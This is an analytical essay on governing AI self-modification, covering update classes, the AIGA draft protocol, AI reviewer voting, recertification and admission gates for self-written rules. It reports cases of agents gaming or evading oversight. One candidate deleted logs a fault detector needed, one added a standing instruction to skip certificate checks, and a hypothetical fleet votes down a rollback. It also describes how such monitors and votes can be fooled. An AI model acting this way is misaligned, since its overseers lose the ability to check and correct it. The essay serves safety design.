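# Governing self-modification by AI systems: update classes, recertification and staged rollout

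## What self-modification is and why it is treated as the riskiest operation

Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system makes, or brings about, in the parts that determine its own later behaviour. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who speculated in the 1960s about machines that design better machines, to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that does the rewriting, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. Today's self-modifying systems generally use a lower standard, keeping a change because it scored well on tests. A test score applies only to the version and cases tested, and the next edit can make it out of date. Governing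 self-modification therefore largely means deciding which changes need new evidence and who judges that evidence.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a scaffold. The model's weights (the numbers inside a trained model) determine how it responds to a given input. The scaffold is the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model, which determine what input the model receives and what its output can do. Designers who worry about safety add a kernel, a protected core that enforces rules, keeps logs and can stop the system. This kernel is named after the kernel of an operating system but is different from it.

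*Infinity Machine* (2026), an account of a research agent that edits its own scaffold, describes a kernel of this kind. The kernel scores the agent's solutions in a separate sandbox and ignores the agent's report of what it ran. Before any scoring, it rejects any edit that changes even a single byte of a kernel file. The scoring programs, hidden test data and passwords are all outside the containers in which the agent runs.

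Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers customers, looks up parcels and pays refunds up to a limit. The agent has four kinds of parts that could change.

| Part | What it holds in the shop's agent | A change the agent might make |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data and memory | Order records, notes on past conversations | Saves a note that a prompt full refund pleases customers whose parcel went missing |
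| Prompts and code | Standing instructions, the routine for refund requests | Rewrites the routine so that it no longer looks up whether the customer signed for the parcel |
| Weights | The language model itself | Trains a copy of the model on its own best-rated conversations and switches to the copy |
| Kernel | The refund limit, the log, the stop command | Raises the limit above which a human must approve a payment |

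Ren and colleagues note that scaffold changes are quick and fairly easy to reverse, while weight changes take longer, cost more and alter behaviour across every task. A sound kernel blocks the last change in the table altogether.

Any of these updates may cause a regression, the loss of something that worked before, and engineers have borrowed several precautions from ordinary software. In shadow mode, a new version runs on live inputs but its outputs take no effect. For example, the new refund routine would decide every real case while the old one kept paying the refunds, and staff could compare the two. A canary release first gives the new version real control for a small share of users, say one customer in a hundred. Rollback restores the earlier version after someone finds a fault. Recertification means approving a previously approved system again after it changes.

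### Arguments for ranking it first

In *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, a draft protocol for controlling agents, Aylward (2026) calls self-modification "the highest risk operation" but mostly doesn't explain why. There are at least five good reasons for this view.

An edit can invalidate the evidence people used to approve a system. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent that refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After it worked through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and saved the lessons in memory, it refused only 54.4% on the same test. Its weights had not changed and nobody had attacked it, yet the first result was no longer a useful guide to its behavior.

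The same problem arises for permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an operator grants access rights to a particular configuration, and that an agent that installs a plug-in or loads new weights may be materially different by its next call. The paper suggests tying the agent's credentials to a cryptographic fingerprint of its prompt, model, tools and memory, so that any change cancels them. Some changes would have to be exempt, because nearly every conversation adds to the shop agent's memory and would otherwise cancel its credentials. The problem is harder in robotics. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), robot-safety standards assume that a machine's behaviour is fixed before certification, and they offer no clear way to recertify one that keeps changing.

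An edit can also change the checks that will judge later edits. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) observes that a candidate update may alter the prompt, retrieval rule or output format through which later evidence arrives. If the shop's agent rewords its closing question so that unhappy customers tend to skip it, every later version will look better than it is. According to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent that keeps an unsafe repair trick endangers the tasks on which it uses the trick, but one that rewrites the procedure for admitting new tricks endangers every update that follows. The tests that people designed for the old procedure may not cover what the new one produces. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues,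 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent interfered with a check. One candidate version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, removed the log entries that a hidden fault detector needed and left the fault in place.

Self-modification can also carry a flaw into later versions of a system. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps nothing, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, scores well with it, and produces working records that are used to train the next model. Both commit the same initial violation, but only the second passes it on. Pu and colleagues describe a real case from Roesner and Kohno's work on Hyperagents, a self-improving system. The experimenters planted tasks involving websites whose security certificates no outside body had vouched for. The component that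 edits the agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, and further rounds of improvement on clean tasks did not remove it. In the run they tested, it disappeared only when the tasks explicitly penalised the flaw.

Small changes also add up, and here a little arithmetic helps. Score some ability worth protecting, such as turning down fraudulent refund claims, between 0 and 1. Suppose an update passes if it loses no more than ε against the version just before it. After *n* updates, each of which passed, the total loss can be as large as *n*ε; with ε at 0.01 and thirty updates, that is 0.30. Lonkar's remedy is to use two comparisons. The thing an update is meant to improve must beat the current version by a set margin, while each protected ability must satisfy

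score(candidate) − score(reference) ≥ −ε,

where the reference version is a fixed earlier one. The permitted loss then stays at ε however many updates pass, until someone replaces the reference, at which point a further allowance opens. The guarantee covers only those abilities that somebody thought to list, and Lonkar has tried the method in simulation and not on a working agent.

The evidence for slow decline is reasonably good. Shao and colleagues measured two models every ten steps over 200 steps of self-training and found that their safety gradually declined. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), performance fell as rules accumulated, even though each rule had passed its own check. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) seeded agents' memories with a mixture of sound and misleading entries, then added simulated users who rewarded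 shortcuts and marked down caution. With those users, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 went wrong in 73.5% of office-style tasks in the first round and 94.0% in the third. Without them, the third-round figure was 84.3%. The first-round figure is high because of the seeding, so the rise matters more than the starting level.

Safety can also decline suddenly. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent for a hundred rounds, asking it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before the collapse and received a high rating for it, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. Ten questions give only a rough measure of safety, but checks scheduled to catch gradual drift could easily miss a change triggered by a single interaction.

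The last argument is that a machine can write proposals faster than people can read them. The best figures come from ordinary software, where people still direct most of the changes. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Half said that the number of proposed code changes per developer had risen by at least a quarter since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has an interest in that answer. But the trend is unsurprising, and an agent that edits itself around the clock would add to the review queue without any developer asking it to.

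### Where the ranking breaks down

An irreversible action in the world can be worse than a reversible edit to an agent. Without any change to itself, the shop's agent could delete the order database and its backups, or post a hundred thousand customers' addresses on a public page. Neither could be undone, whereas a bad sentence in the agent's prompt takes a minute to remove. Gong and colleagues make the same point with an electricity grid, where restoring the old control policy does not stop a cascade of failures already under way.

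Defenders of the ranking can rightly point out that reversing an edit restores the text but does not undo what the agent did under its influence. The harm from an edit is therefore roughly the number of actions the agent takes before somebody notices, times the added chance that each goes wrong, times the damage when one does. Suppose the shop handles 2,000 refund requests a day, an edit raises the share of wrongful refunds from 1% to 3%, the average refund is 40 euros, and nobody notices for a week. The edit costs the shop 11,200 euros, which it would rather lose than the database.

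The figure is low because the agent's permissions have not changed. While they stay the same, an edit can make some actions more likely but cannot make new ones possible. An edit that lifts the refund limit, or switches off the log that would have revealed the problem in a day, is not limited in this way. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' call for safeguards in proportion to an update's scope, persistence and potential spread.

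Edits can also usually wait, an advantage the ranking doesn't account for. A customer wants an answer now, but a new refund routine can be held overnight while someone tests it. The kernel in *Infinity Machine* makes use of this by setting aside for review any self-modification whose measured gain is suspiciously large. The ranking is therefore false as a claim that every edit is riskier than every action. It is much more plausible for edits that affect permissions, checks or the procedure for making further edits.

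Most writers distinguish self-modification from learning by persistence, meaning whether a change lasts beyond the current task. Ren and colleagues exclude working state, such as the intermediate plans an agent drops when a task ends. In Pu and colleagues' example, a coding agent forgets to run its tests. A reminder for the current job is a temporary adjustment, but keeping that reminder in the prompt for all later jobs changes the agent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of agent: a stateful agent keeps information between conversations, an adaptive agent revises that information from experience, and a self-evolving agent revises it inside its own running loop, where the revisions can alter later behaviour.

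By any of these tests, the shop's agent modifies itself when it notes that a customer prefers email, so the tests are too broad to single out the riskiest changes. Chen and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between permission to store something and authority to let it influence a decision. For example, "Parcel 4471 went missing and the customer received a full refund" is a record. It becomes a rule when the agent retrieves it as grounds for paying the next claimant, whose parcel arrived, even though nobody has edited the text. A check on what enters memory will therefore miss some of the changes that matter, so retrieval needs a check as well.

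Weights raise the opposite difficulty, because an agent can leave its own weights untouched and still produce the conversations its owner uses to train it every night. Ren and colleagues count this as an indirect form of self-improvement, and the definition includes the words "or brings about" to cover it. The fewer steps people still perform, the more the process counts as *self*-modification. Gong and colleagues use the term "loop closure" for the extent to which the system itself sets the tasks, gathers the feedback, and proposes, selects and applies the change.

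### When the system writes the proposal

Most of the points above would also apply if engineers made every change, because their updates also invalidate earlier test results, persist and accumulate. Some things differ when the AI system proposes the change.

Lonkar stresses that self-generated proposals are adaptive, in that each may depend on how the evaluator scored the last. An engineer who tries three versions against a test can still mostly trust the result, but a system that tries three thousand will find some that do well on the test and on little else. Lonkar would therefore freeze each candidate before drawing the cases used to judge it, and draw new cases if the result prompts a revision. The scoring method also needs rechecking for each candidate, because an update can change the style of an agent's answers in ways that an automated judge happens to score higher.

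Reviewers are also less independent when a system modifies itself. Pu and colleagues note that research agents can control the experiments, the scoring and the write-up, which leaves the reviewer assessing the agent's own account. Engineers write partial accounts too, but a colleague can question them and an employer can hold them responsible. People who retrain a model select the data and can add examples of safe behaviour, whereas no one selects the experience an agent learns from. Shao and colleagues point out that this leaves much less opportunity to add such examples.

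The 2026 surveys draw a common principle from these differences, which is that whatever proposes an update must not also approve it. Gong and colleagues want the authority to approve lasting updates kept separate from the ability to propose them, with stronger separation when an update affects the evaluator or the update procedure. Pu and colleagues would let a candidate suggest a new safeguard but not approve it alone. They would keep final approval, the root permissions and the power to restore earlier versions outside anything the candidate can edit. They infer this from observed cases of tampering and say that its effectiveness still needs testing. The inference still seems safe, because if the shop's agent proposes a refund rule, measures its success and then accepts it, a single mistaken belief about what customers want can pass through all three steps unchecked.

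In the survey Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code the same agents wrote, and only 14% said they had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

Adding a second model is the easy remedy, but it may help less than it appears to. Gong and colleagues warn that evaluators with shared training data can share blind spots, and Pu and colleagues cite work in which some exploits survived a panel of judges with no members in common. The evidence also has to be independent, with tests the proposer has not seen and results it did not produce. Even a check outside the agent's control can be flawed. *Infinity Machine* reports that two of the verifiers its human operator wrote were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone repaired them.

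The principle also does not require a person to read every edit, which the review figures suggest is impossible. Lonkar would leave tool permissions and spending limits to fixed rules that a program can enforce, and keep human review for changes with a large or uncertain effect. Lonkar adds that a trained classifier may help sort the queue but should not be the only barrier where a violation would be unacceptable. Any such arrangement needs a way to sort edits by risk before anyone has studied them closely, and the system that wrote the edits should not do the sorting.

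## A proposed protocol with four classes of update

Aylward's AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA) divides updates into four classes: data, application logic, core model and kernel. To change itself, an agent submits a proposal, five AI reviewers vote on it, a human board decides doubtful cases, and approved changes go out in stages. This scheme takes up only about a page of a much longer plan for certifying and policing agents, so anyone building the system would have to guess at several rules on which its safety depends.

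AIGA has no official force. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Aylward posted one version in November 2025 and a revision in January 2026 whose rules on updates are practically the same. The task force's website lists the revision as an individual submission that no group has taken up for publication. Drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. The November version has expired, the January version was due to expire on 30 July 2026, and there is no public sign of a later version or a working implementation. AIGA is therefore useful as a worked-out idea, but there is no evidence of how it performs.

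### Tiers and the kernel

Every agent under AIGA holds a certificate from an Authority, a regional hub that registers agents, approves their riskier actions and can shut them down. The Authority confirms the agent's tier, from T0 to T4. The tier depends on the harm the agent could do, the money and sensitive data it handles, how independently it acts, whether it can modify itself and whether its actions can be undone.

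| Tier | Examples | Protection for the kernel | Approval by the Authority | Check-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 minimal | Chatbots, filters | Software check | Audit only | Every 24 hours |
| T1 low | Coding assistants | Software check and audit | Asynchronous, 5 seconds | Every hour |
| T2 medium | Trading bots, vehicles | Certified hardware or a secure enclave | Asynchronous, 1 second | Every 5 minutes |
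| T3 high | Critical infrastructure, artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Several secure enclaves and a hardware key store | Synchronous, 100 milliseconds | Continuous |
| T4 restricted | Weapons, export-controlled AGI | Isolation from networks, control by several parties | Human in the loop | Real time |

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read or alter. Aylward calls the table illustrative and tunable, so its exact figures matter less than the principle that higher-stakes updates should get stricter oversight.

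The kernel intercepts any operation through which the agent might affect something, such as running code, changing files or opening network connections. If it has no stored answer, it sends the Authority a permission request. Aylward makes four constraints permanent: nobody can modify the kernel's code, disable its logging or bypass its approvals at T2 and above, and every kernel must have a kill switch.

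The online shop's agent from the previous section mostly talks to customers, which suggests T0. But it also pays refunds, so an Authority might well put it at T2 with the trading bots.

### The route of an update

Aylward says the four classes reflect levels of risk but defines none of them, and states requirements for only one: "A core model swap, for example, requires human review and recertification." No table combines the classes with the tiers, so a data update to a chatbot follows the same written procedure as one to a power station's controller.

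The procedure starts with the agent's proposal, which has five fields: the type of update, a justification, a hash of the code changes, any changes in capability, and test results. The hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, lets the Authority confirm that the change installed is the one reviewed. Reviewers cannot tell from the hash what the change does. They would need the code changes themselves, and the proposal has no field for them. The agent that wrote the change also supplies the test results and makes the initial classification.

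The proposal then goes to the "Warden Triumvirate", which despite the name is a council of five separately sandboxed AI systems. If enough of them (Aylward suggests three) judge the proposal low-risk, the Authority automatically approves it and issues a token that permits the change. If any Warden flags it as high-risk, or if the Wardens disagree, the proposal goes to a Human Review Board, where a quorum, such as three of five members, must sign before the Authority issues the token.

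An approved update goes through a canary release, shadow mode and a gradual rollout, in that order, under extra monitoring. Starting with shadow mode would be safer because it exposes no customers to the new version's decisions. Aylward does not specify how long the stages last, what share of users they cover or when to stop. Lonkar would set the stopping conditions before the canary begins and name someone with authority to stop it. Lonkar would also forbid the new version to edit itself during the canary, because an edited version would no longer be the one that passed the tests.

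If something goes wrong, the Authority can send a signed command that forces the agent back to an earlier state known to be good. But restoring the old files may not be enough. Lonkar points out that a change to stored memory may need its own snapshot, and that old prompts may depend on old versions of tools.

Agents must also pass adversarial tests, in which testers try to make them misbehave, before they gain certain new capabilities. Aylward's examples are arbitrary code execution, internet access and self-modification. These capabilities overlap. An agent that can run arbitrary code could probably rewrite its own prompts without passing the test for self-modification, and only the kernel's control over file changes prevents this.

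### Two proposals from the shop

Suppose a supplier sends the shop an updated product database with 3,000 new prices and descriptions. The agent files a proposal of type "data", reports no change in capability, and attaches its answers to 500 sample questions about the products. The proposal's field for code changes does not apply. All five Wardens judge the update low-risk, the Authority issues a token, and the staged release of the database begins.

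This is a heavy procedure for updating a price list. During the canary, one customer in a hundred would see the new prices while everyone else saw the old ones. AIGA may contain a shortcut for shops that change prices every night. The kernel allows any intercepted action that a stored policy already covers, so the Authority could approve all future catalogue refreshes at once. Aylward does not say whether updates may use this route.

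The shortcut would be reasonable for prices but riskier for text. If the new catalogue includes a line that staff should waive the signature check for fragile goods, the agent may treat it as an instruction when it next handles a refund. The line would then change the agent's logic despite being classed as data. Chen and colleagues describe a similar shift in an agent's notes. A note to retry with a shorter plan is a performance tip. After several failures caused by missing consent, the agent may rewrite the note to require confirmation before acting on external accounts, which makes it a safety rule. A later edit could remove that rule, and under AIGA the edit would probably count as a data update.

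Suppose the agent proposes switching to a cheaper language model. A model swap requires human review, but the voting procedure makes no exception for one, so five low-risk votes would trigger automatic approval. The sensible reading is that the update's class overrides the vote and the proposal goes straight to the board. Three members sign, and a second regional Authority probably has to agree, since AIGA requires that for high-risk approvals.

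Recertification presumably repeats the original certification. The Authority would test the agent's capabilities, check the kernel's integrity, attack the agent in a sandbox and issue a new certificate with the appropriate tier. Aylward does not say whether recertification happens before the canary release or uses its results. Once approved, the new model begins serving some of the customers, and if it starts paying refunds it should refuse, the Authority orders a return to the old model.

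This works only if the agent labels the swap correctly. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a working agent that edits its own code and can choose which company's model it runs on. It warns that switching a request to another provider can change the agent's abilities, refusals and costs with no visible change in how it handles tasks, so it treats the choice of model as an audited setting. In the shop's agent, the switch could be one edited line in a settings file, which looks like a change to data or logic. AIGA's integrity checks might not detect it either, because up to T2 the checks Aylward describes cover the kernel's code and not the model.

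### Where the rules conflict

Aylward makes "kernel update" one of the four classes but forbids agents in every tier from modifying the kernel. Perhaps the class is for human maintainers. They need some way to change the kernel, because security flaws have to be fixed and Aylward's rules for restarting a stopped agent include the condition "must apply patch". *Infinity Machine* works this way. Its human operator fixed kernel bugs and three times wrote new search strategies by hand, which counted as kernel changes under the system's own rules and influenced later results. AIGA has no procedure for checking such changes.

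A separate draft with the same acronym, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Architecture (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026), is stricter. Every 60 seconds, agents in its two highest risk classes must prove with a hardware-signed message that their running program matches a fixed hash. A legitimate patch would fail this check until somebody registered a new hash, so control over the register would matter as much as control over the code.

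The voting rules conflict too. Suppose three Wardens vote low-risk and two vote high-risk. The proposal has the three votes it needs for automatic approval and also two flags, either of which should send it to the board. How much this matters depends on how good the Wardens are. If each independently flags a harmful update with probability *p*, and one flag is enough, the update reaches the board with probability

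1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

For *p* = 0.7, the probability is 99.8%. If three low-risk votes are enough to classify an update as low-risk, at least three Wardens must flag it to prevent that, and the probability drops to 83.7%.

The stricter one-flag rule would send far more harmless updates to the board. If each Warden wrongly flags one harmless update in ten, the board would receive 41% of them, against 0.9% under the majority rule. With 200 harmless proposals a day, that is 82 cases instead of about two, each needing three signatures. Aylward added the Wardens partly to prevent "governance fatigue", in which reviewers worn down by too many requests let a malicious change through, and a one-flag rule could bring that problem back.

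One could reconcile the rules by letting three low-risk votes suffice only if no Warden objects, for example when the other two have not answered. But an attacker who delayed two Wardens would then need to fool only the other three. The chance that all three miss the harmful update is 2.7%, compared with 0.2% for all five.

These figures optimistically assume that the Wardens make mistakes independently, but AI reviewers can share blind spots. If all five Wardens always voted alike, they would be no better than a single Warden, and a harmful update would reach the board 70% of the time under either rule.

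*Ouroboros* gives some idea of the workload. Its longest-running public instance, Hope, made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself in 161 days, about nine a day, and its reviewers blocked 63.5% of attempts in the recent period. At that rate, if every blocked edit went to a human board, this one agent would generate about six cases a day. Hope's reviewers judge edits against a broad set of written principles, so Wardens looking only for serious risks might flag fewer. Still, a board responsible for thousands of such agents could not keep up.

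The voting rule also conflicts with rollback. At T3 and T4, agents may vote on a validly signed command from the Authority if their internal policy treats it as anomalous. Aylward's example is an order that would shut down a hospital. If more than 75% vote to reject the command, the whole group ignores it, enters a restricted mode and alerts the human board. This is meant to protect against a hacked or malicious Authority, which is a real danger in a system that gives one body a kill switch. But Aylward does not exempt rollbacks, which are also signed commands, so agents could vote to reject one.

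In a fleet of 200 agents, a flawed update could make agents treat its own removal as anomalous. During a canary on 20 agents, the other 180 can outvote them. Once the rollout reaches 151 agents, the updated ones have enough votes to reject the rollback. The fleet would therefore be least able to reverse an update when the most agents run it. Restricted mode limits the damage by allowing only operations approved in advance as safe, but the flawed version stays installed. The danger would also be smaller if the policy that judges commands is inside the kernel, where an ordinary update cannot change it. Razzhigaev and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping shutdown, rollback and replacement under the operator's authority, and they forbid any code, prompt or argument from the agent to delay an emergency stop.

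Recertification may also be missed because nobody notices that it is needed. Aylward requires it when an agent's capabilities increase, and the agent is supposed to declare the increase on the proposal form. This works for a new permission such as internet access, but less well if a revised prompt makes the shop's agent much better at talking customers out of valid claims. No named capability has changed, and the agent may not know that it has improved. AIGA lacks the numerical trigger in *Infinity Machine*, which sends an edit to human review if its measured gain is above 0.3 on the scoring scale. Even that trigger would miss seven successive gains of 0.05, which total 0.35, and it detects only what the tests measure. AIGA also requires periodic recertification, which should eventually catch some missed increases, but Aylward sets no interval.

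Aylward relies on the Wardens to stop small approved changes from adding up to a large one. But they judge one proposal at a time, and the procedure doesn't give them the agent's history or a fixed reference version to compare it with. They could therefore miss cumulative decline like that in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*.

### Other ways of sorting changes

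AIGA classifies updates by the kind of component they change. This is convenient because a program can usually tell a database from source code, but the kind of component is a poor guide to the harm a change could do. Other writers classify updates by what the change would let the agent do, how much of the system it affects, or how deep in the system it goes.

Lonkar classifies changes mainly by the permissions and workflows they affect. A low-impact change alters wording or a minor search preference while leaving permissions and tools alone. A medium-impact change affects how the agent retrieves memories, routes tasks or carries out a job with several steps. A high-impact change affects sensitive data access, financial workflows, outside actions or safety controls, so even a one-line edit to the shop's refund routine gets close scrutiny. The organisation sets the level before testing. The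 level determines who must approve the change, how widely and how long the canary runs, and who may reverse it, but not whether the change passes the statistical tests.

An agent's formal permissions can understate what it can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a coding agent that installs a software package and can then do anything the package can do. A browser agent that adds an extension may gain access to the cookies that keep a user logged in. A gate that sorts updates by permissions would have to examine the access that each new component brings, as well as the agent's formal permissions.

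Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, prefer to ask how far a change's effects extend, which they call its radius. A temporary script affects one task, a new rule for when to use a skill affects many, and a change to the evaluator or to permissions can affect the whole system. They stress that the most dangerous update isn't necessarily the largest. For instance, a small edit to the program that generates test questions could remove the difficult ones without anyone noticing.

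The proposal form also improves on AIGA's by requiring each update to name an independent observation that could show the claimed benefit to be false, in addition to what changed, why, and what effect the proposer expects. Similarly, the kernel in *Infinity Machine* compares the improvements an editing agent predicted with the results on each task, and the system makes less use of an agent whose predictions keep failing. A form like this gives the proposer a reason not to exaggerate.

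Sorting updates by depth assumes that some parts of a system control others. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) separates a system's working rules, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria for keeping a change. This gives four cases: acting without changing the organisation, changing a low-level rule, changing a control rule or a mechanism of change, and changing the criteria. Koch treats depth as separate from self-knowledge, so a system can make a deep change without internally representing what it is changing. If that is right, the justification an agent writes on its form is weak evidence of how deep the change goes.

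Koch aims to compare minds and machines, not to rank risks, but others draw practical rules from depth. *Layered Mutability* (2026) divides an agent into five layers, with the original training at the bottom. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that production systems bar an agent from changing its own weights, since that could alter its values. It allows new skills (reusable routines) after they pass sandbox tests and a human reviewer approves them. It also argues that an agent limited to approved tools cannot write a skill that exceeds its original scope. That is true of each tool on its own, but combining tools can have effects people didn't expect. The shop's agent is allowed to look up addresses and send emails, and a skill that combines the two could send a customer list to a stranger.

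The table applies these schemes to four possible changes in the shop. The placements are approximate because none of the schemes includes exact tests.

| Change | AIGA class (Aylward) | Permissions (Lonkar) | Radius (Yang and colleagues) | Depth (Koch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prices in the catalogue | Data | Low | Answers about those products | No rule changes |
| Refund routine skips the signature check | Logic | High | Refund requests | Low-level rule |
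| Retrained model with the same permissions | Model swap | Not listed | Whole system | Low-level rules, if the training method and goal stay the same |
| Customers who skip the survey count as satisfied | Logic | Low, unless someone sees it as a safety control | Every later update | Evaluation criterion |

The retrained model and the survey change are the hardest to classify. Classifying by depth alone puts the retrained model in the same class as the refund edit, although the new model could alter every answer the agent gives. The survey change looks minor when classified by component or permission, but it corrupts the evidence for every later decision. Classifying by radius handles both correctly, but it requires someone to predict how far an effect will spread, which is often what the tests are meant to find out.

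A cautious Authority could rate each change under several schemes and apply the highest rating. This would send more changes to people, but much of the rating could be automatic. Engineers could list in advance the files that hold permissions, evaluation rules, model settings and the update procedure, and treat any edit to them as high-risk. *Ouroboros* already does something like this, with three modes that the owner can choose from. One blocks all edits to the agent's own code, another allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and the most permissive allows edits to protected files after review. The agent then has no say in how its change is classified. A list of protected files would still miss the sentence about fragile goods, because that sentence is in a product catalogue that the shop expects to change every night.

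## Data updates: agents that write their own rules and memories

Most of what an agent can change about itself is text, such as its saved notes, summaries of old conversations and instructions to itself for next time. Under Aylward's scheme these edits would mostly count as data updates, the class that sounds least dangerous. That ranking makes some sense, because anyone can read and delete text, whereas a change to a model's weights is unreadable. But experiments have found that a rule that fixes one problem often causes another, and that deleting a text does not always undo its effects.

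### An outside gate for self-written rules

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati and colleagues wrap software called the Harness around an agent whose weights never change. The agent writes short behavioural rules for itself, and the Harness acts as an admission gate that controls which rules are kept after the current session. The agent cannot use its tools to edit the gate, the scoring program, the stored test cases or the record of past decisions.

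The loop has four steps: Detect, Notice, Heal and Validate. After each turn, an automated evaluator scores the agent's progress between 0 and 1. A single low score doesn't trigger an alarm, because scores are often low midway through long tasks. An alarm is triggered if ten turns pass without a meaningful gain while the best score so far is below 0.5, or if the score falls more than 0.15 below its best. The evaluator then looks for a concrete mistake, such as a wrong tool call, and only a confirmed mistake becomes a stored test case. The Harness posts a notice in a workspace outside the conversation. The agent reads it, inspects what went wrong and writes a candidate rule.

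To validate the rule, the Harness reruns up to three sessions in which the agent failed in the same way, and up to two "protected" sessions that include something it did well, this time with the rule in force. If Δⱼ(*s*) is the change in metric *j* on session *s*, the gate keeps the rule when

Δ_target(*s*) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed session, and

Δⱼ(*s*) > −0.05 for every metric *j* and every replayed session *s*.

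The gate rejects any rule that causes a loss, however large the gain. Suppose an agent keeps deleting the wrong file and proposes a rule to check the path before any destructive action. The gate keeps the rule if it raises the target score by 0.30 and nothing else drops, but discards it if it also makes the agent worse at something it used to do well.

When a task is impractical to replay because the whole environment would need rebuilding, the Harness monitors the next three sessions instead and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes at least five percentage points rarer. If there is no earlier record, it uses a prior failure rate of 100%, so one clean session out of three is enough to keep the rule. If the failure actually occurs in half of all sessions, a rule that does nothing has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of passing. This forward trial doesn't test for side effects, and the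 rule is live during the trial, so an untested refund rule in the online shop would be paying real refunds.

### What the gate caught

Tayebati and colleagues ran agents with and without the Harness on three benchmark families: AppWorld (tasks across everyday apps), Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and τ²-bench (customer service for an airline and a retailer). Four models each attempted four sets of tasks, for 16 paired runs.

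The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244. The forward-trial figures below follow by subtraction.

| How the gate decided | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 420 | 383 |
| Forward trial | 824 | 679 |
| Total | 1,244 | 1,062 |

Of the 383 rules rejected on replay, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. These were a third of the 631 rules that fixed their target in replay, and an agent that kept whatever solved the problem at hand would have kept all 631. However, about two thirds of the rules that persisted got in through the forward trial, which didn't test for side effects. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, the gate kept all 70 proposals.

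The replay test can miss harmful rules. If a rule spoils one past success in twenty, replaying two protected sessions has only about a 10% chance of revealing the damage, and raising that chance to 90% would take 45 sessions. The test can also reject harmless rules, because agents behave a little differently on every run. Five sessions scored on four metrics produce twenty scores. If each score has a 3% chance of dropping by 0.05 through luck, and the drops are independent, the gate will reject 46% of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat replays to check whether the verdicts agreed, so some of the 211 conflicts may be due to chance. The test surely missed other conflicts.

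Five replays can reveal a large improvement but can hardly reveal a modest one, because small effects take more evidence to detect. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) describes a stricter, statistical test for admitting agents' skills. Two skills with large benefits passed after 11 to 16 task variants. In another trial, the model passed 471 of 600 variants with the added text and 457 without it, and the test ended without admitting the text.

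Agents with the Harness completed slightly more tasks in all 16 pairs, though the difference was statistically clear in only two. In the largest comparison, the average score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Some of the gain may come from doing more work, since the Harness agents usually took more turns and the total bill was 72% higher. Delay is the bigger practical obstacle. The Harness raised the average time for a retail task from 20 seconds to 175 with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, and few customers would wait that long for an answer.

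### Approved rules can still add up to a loss

In the AppWorld run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last. Meanwhile, the agent's lead over an unmodified copy fell from +0.017 to +0.009, then +0.006, and finally −0.016. By the end, the agent was performing slightly worse than the copy and reading two and a half times as much text per turn.

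All those rules had passed the gate. Tayebati and colleagues infer that the rules were harmful together, not individually, because they either competed for the model's attention or gave conflicting advice. That inference is weakly supported, since a gate that checks two past successes could easily admit rules that are bad on their own. The decline might even be due to chance. Three of the five runs they tracked this way trended upwards, and if there were no real effect, at least one run in five would still show a trend this strong about one time in ten. On the same tasks, an agent using GPT-5.6 Terra reached 47 rules and stayed ahead throughout.

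However, there is independent evidence that good rules can clash. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) reports that the success rate fell by 8 percentage points when a library grew from 37 to 58 skills, although each skill had passed the individual checks.

The Harness has a second check for this problem, which reruns every stored case under all the active rules and fails the set if any score drops by 0.05. That check could not have detected Luna's decline, because the stored cases come only from sessions with a confirmed mistake, and an average loss of 0.016 spread over many tasks need not push any one case past the threshold. Reruns may also miss what happens in live use, because the agent normally sees only an index of its rule files and chooses which to open.

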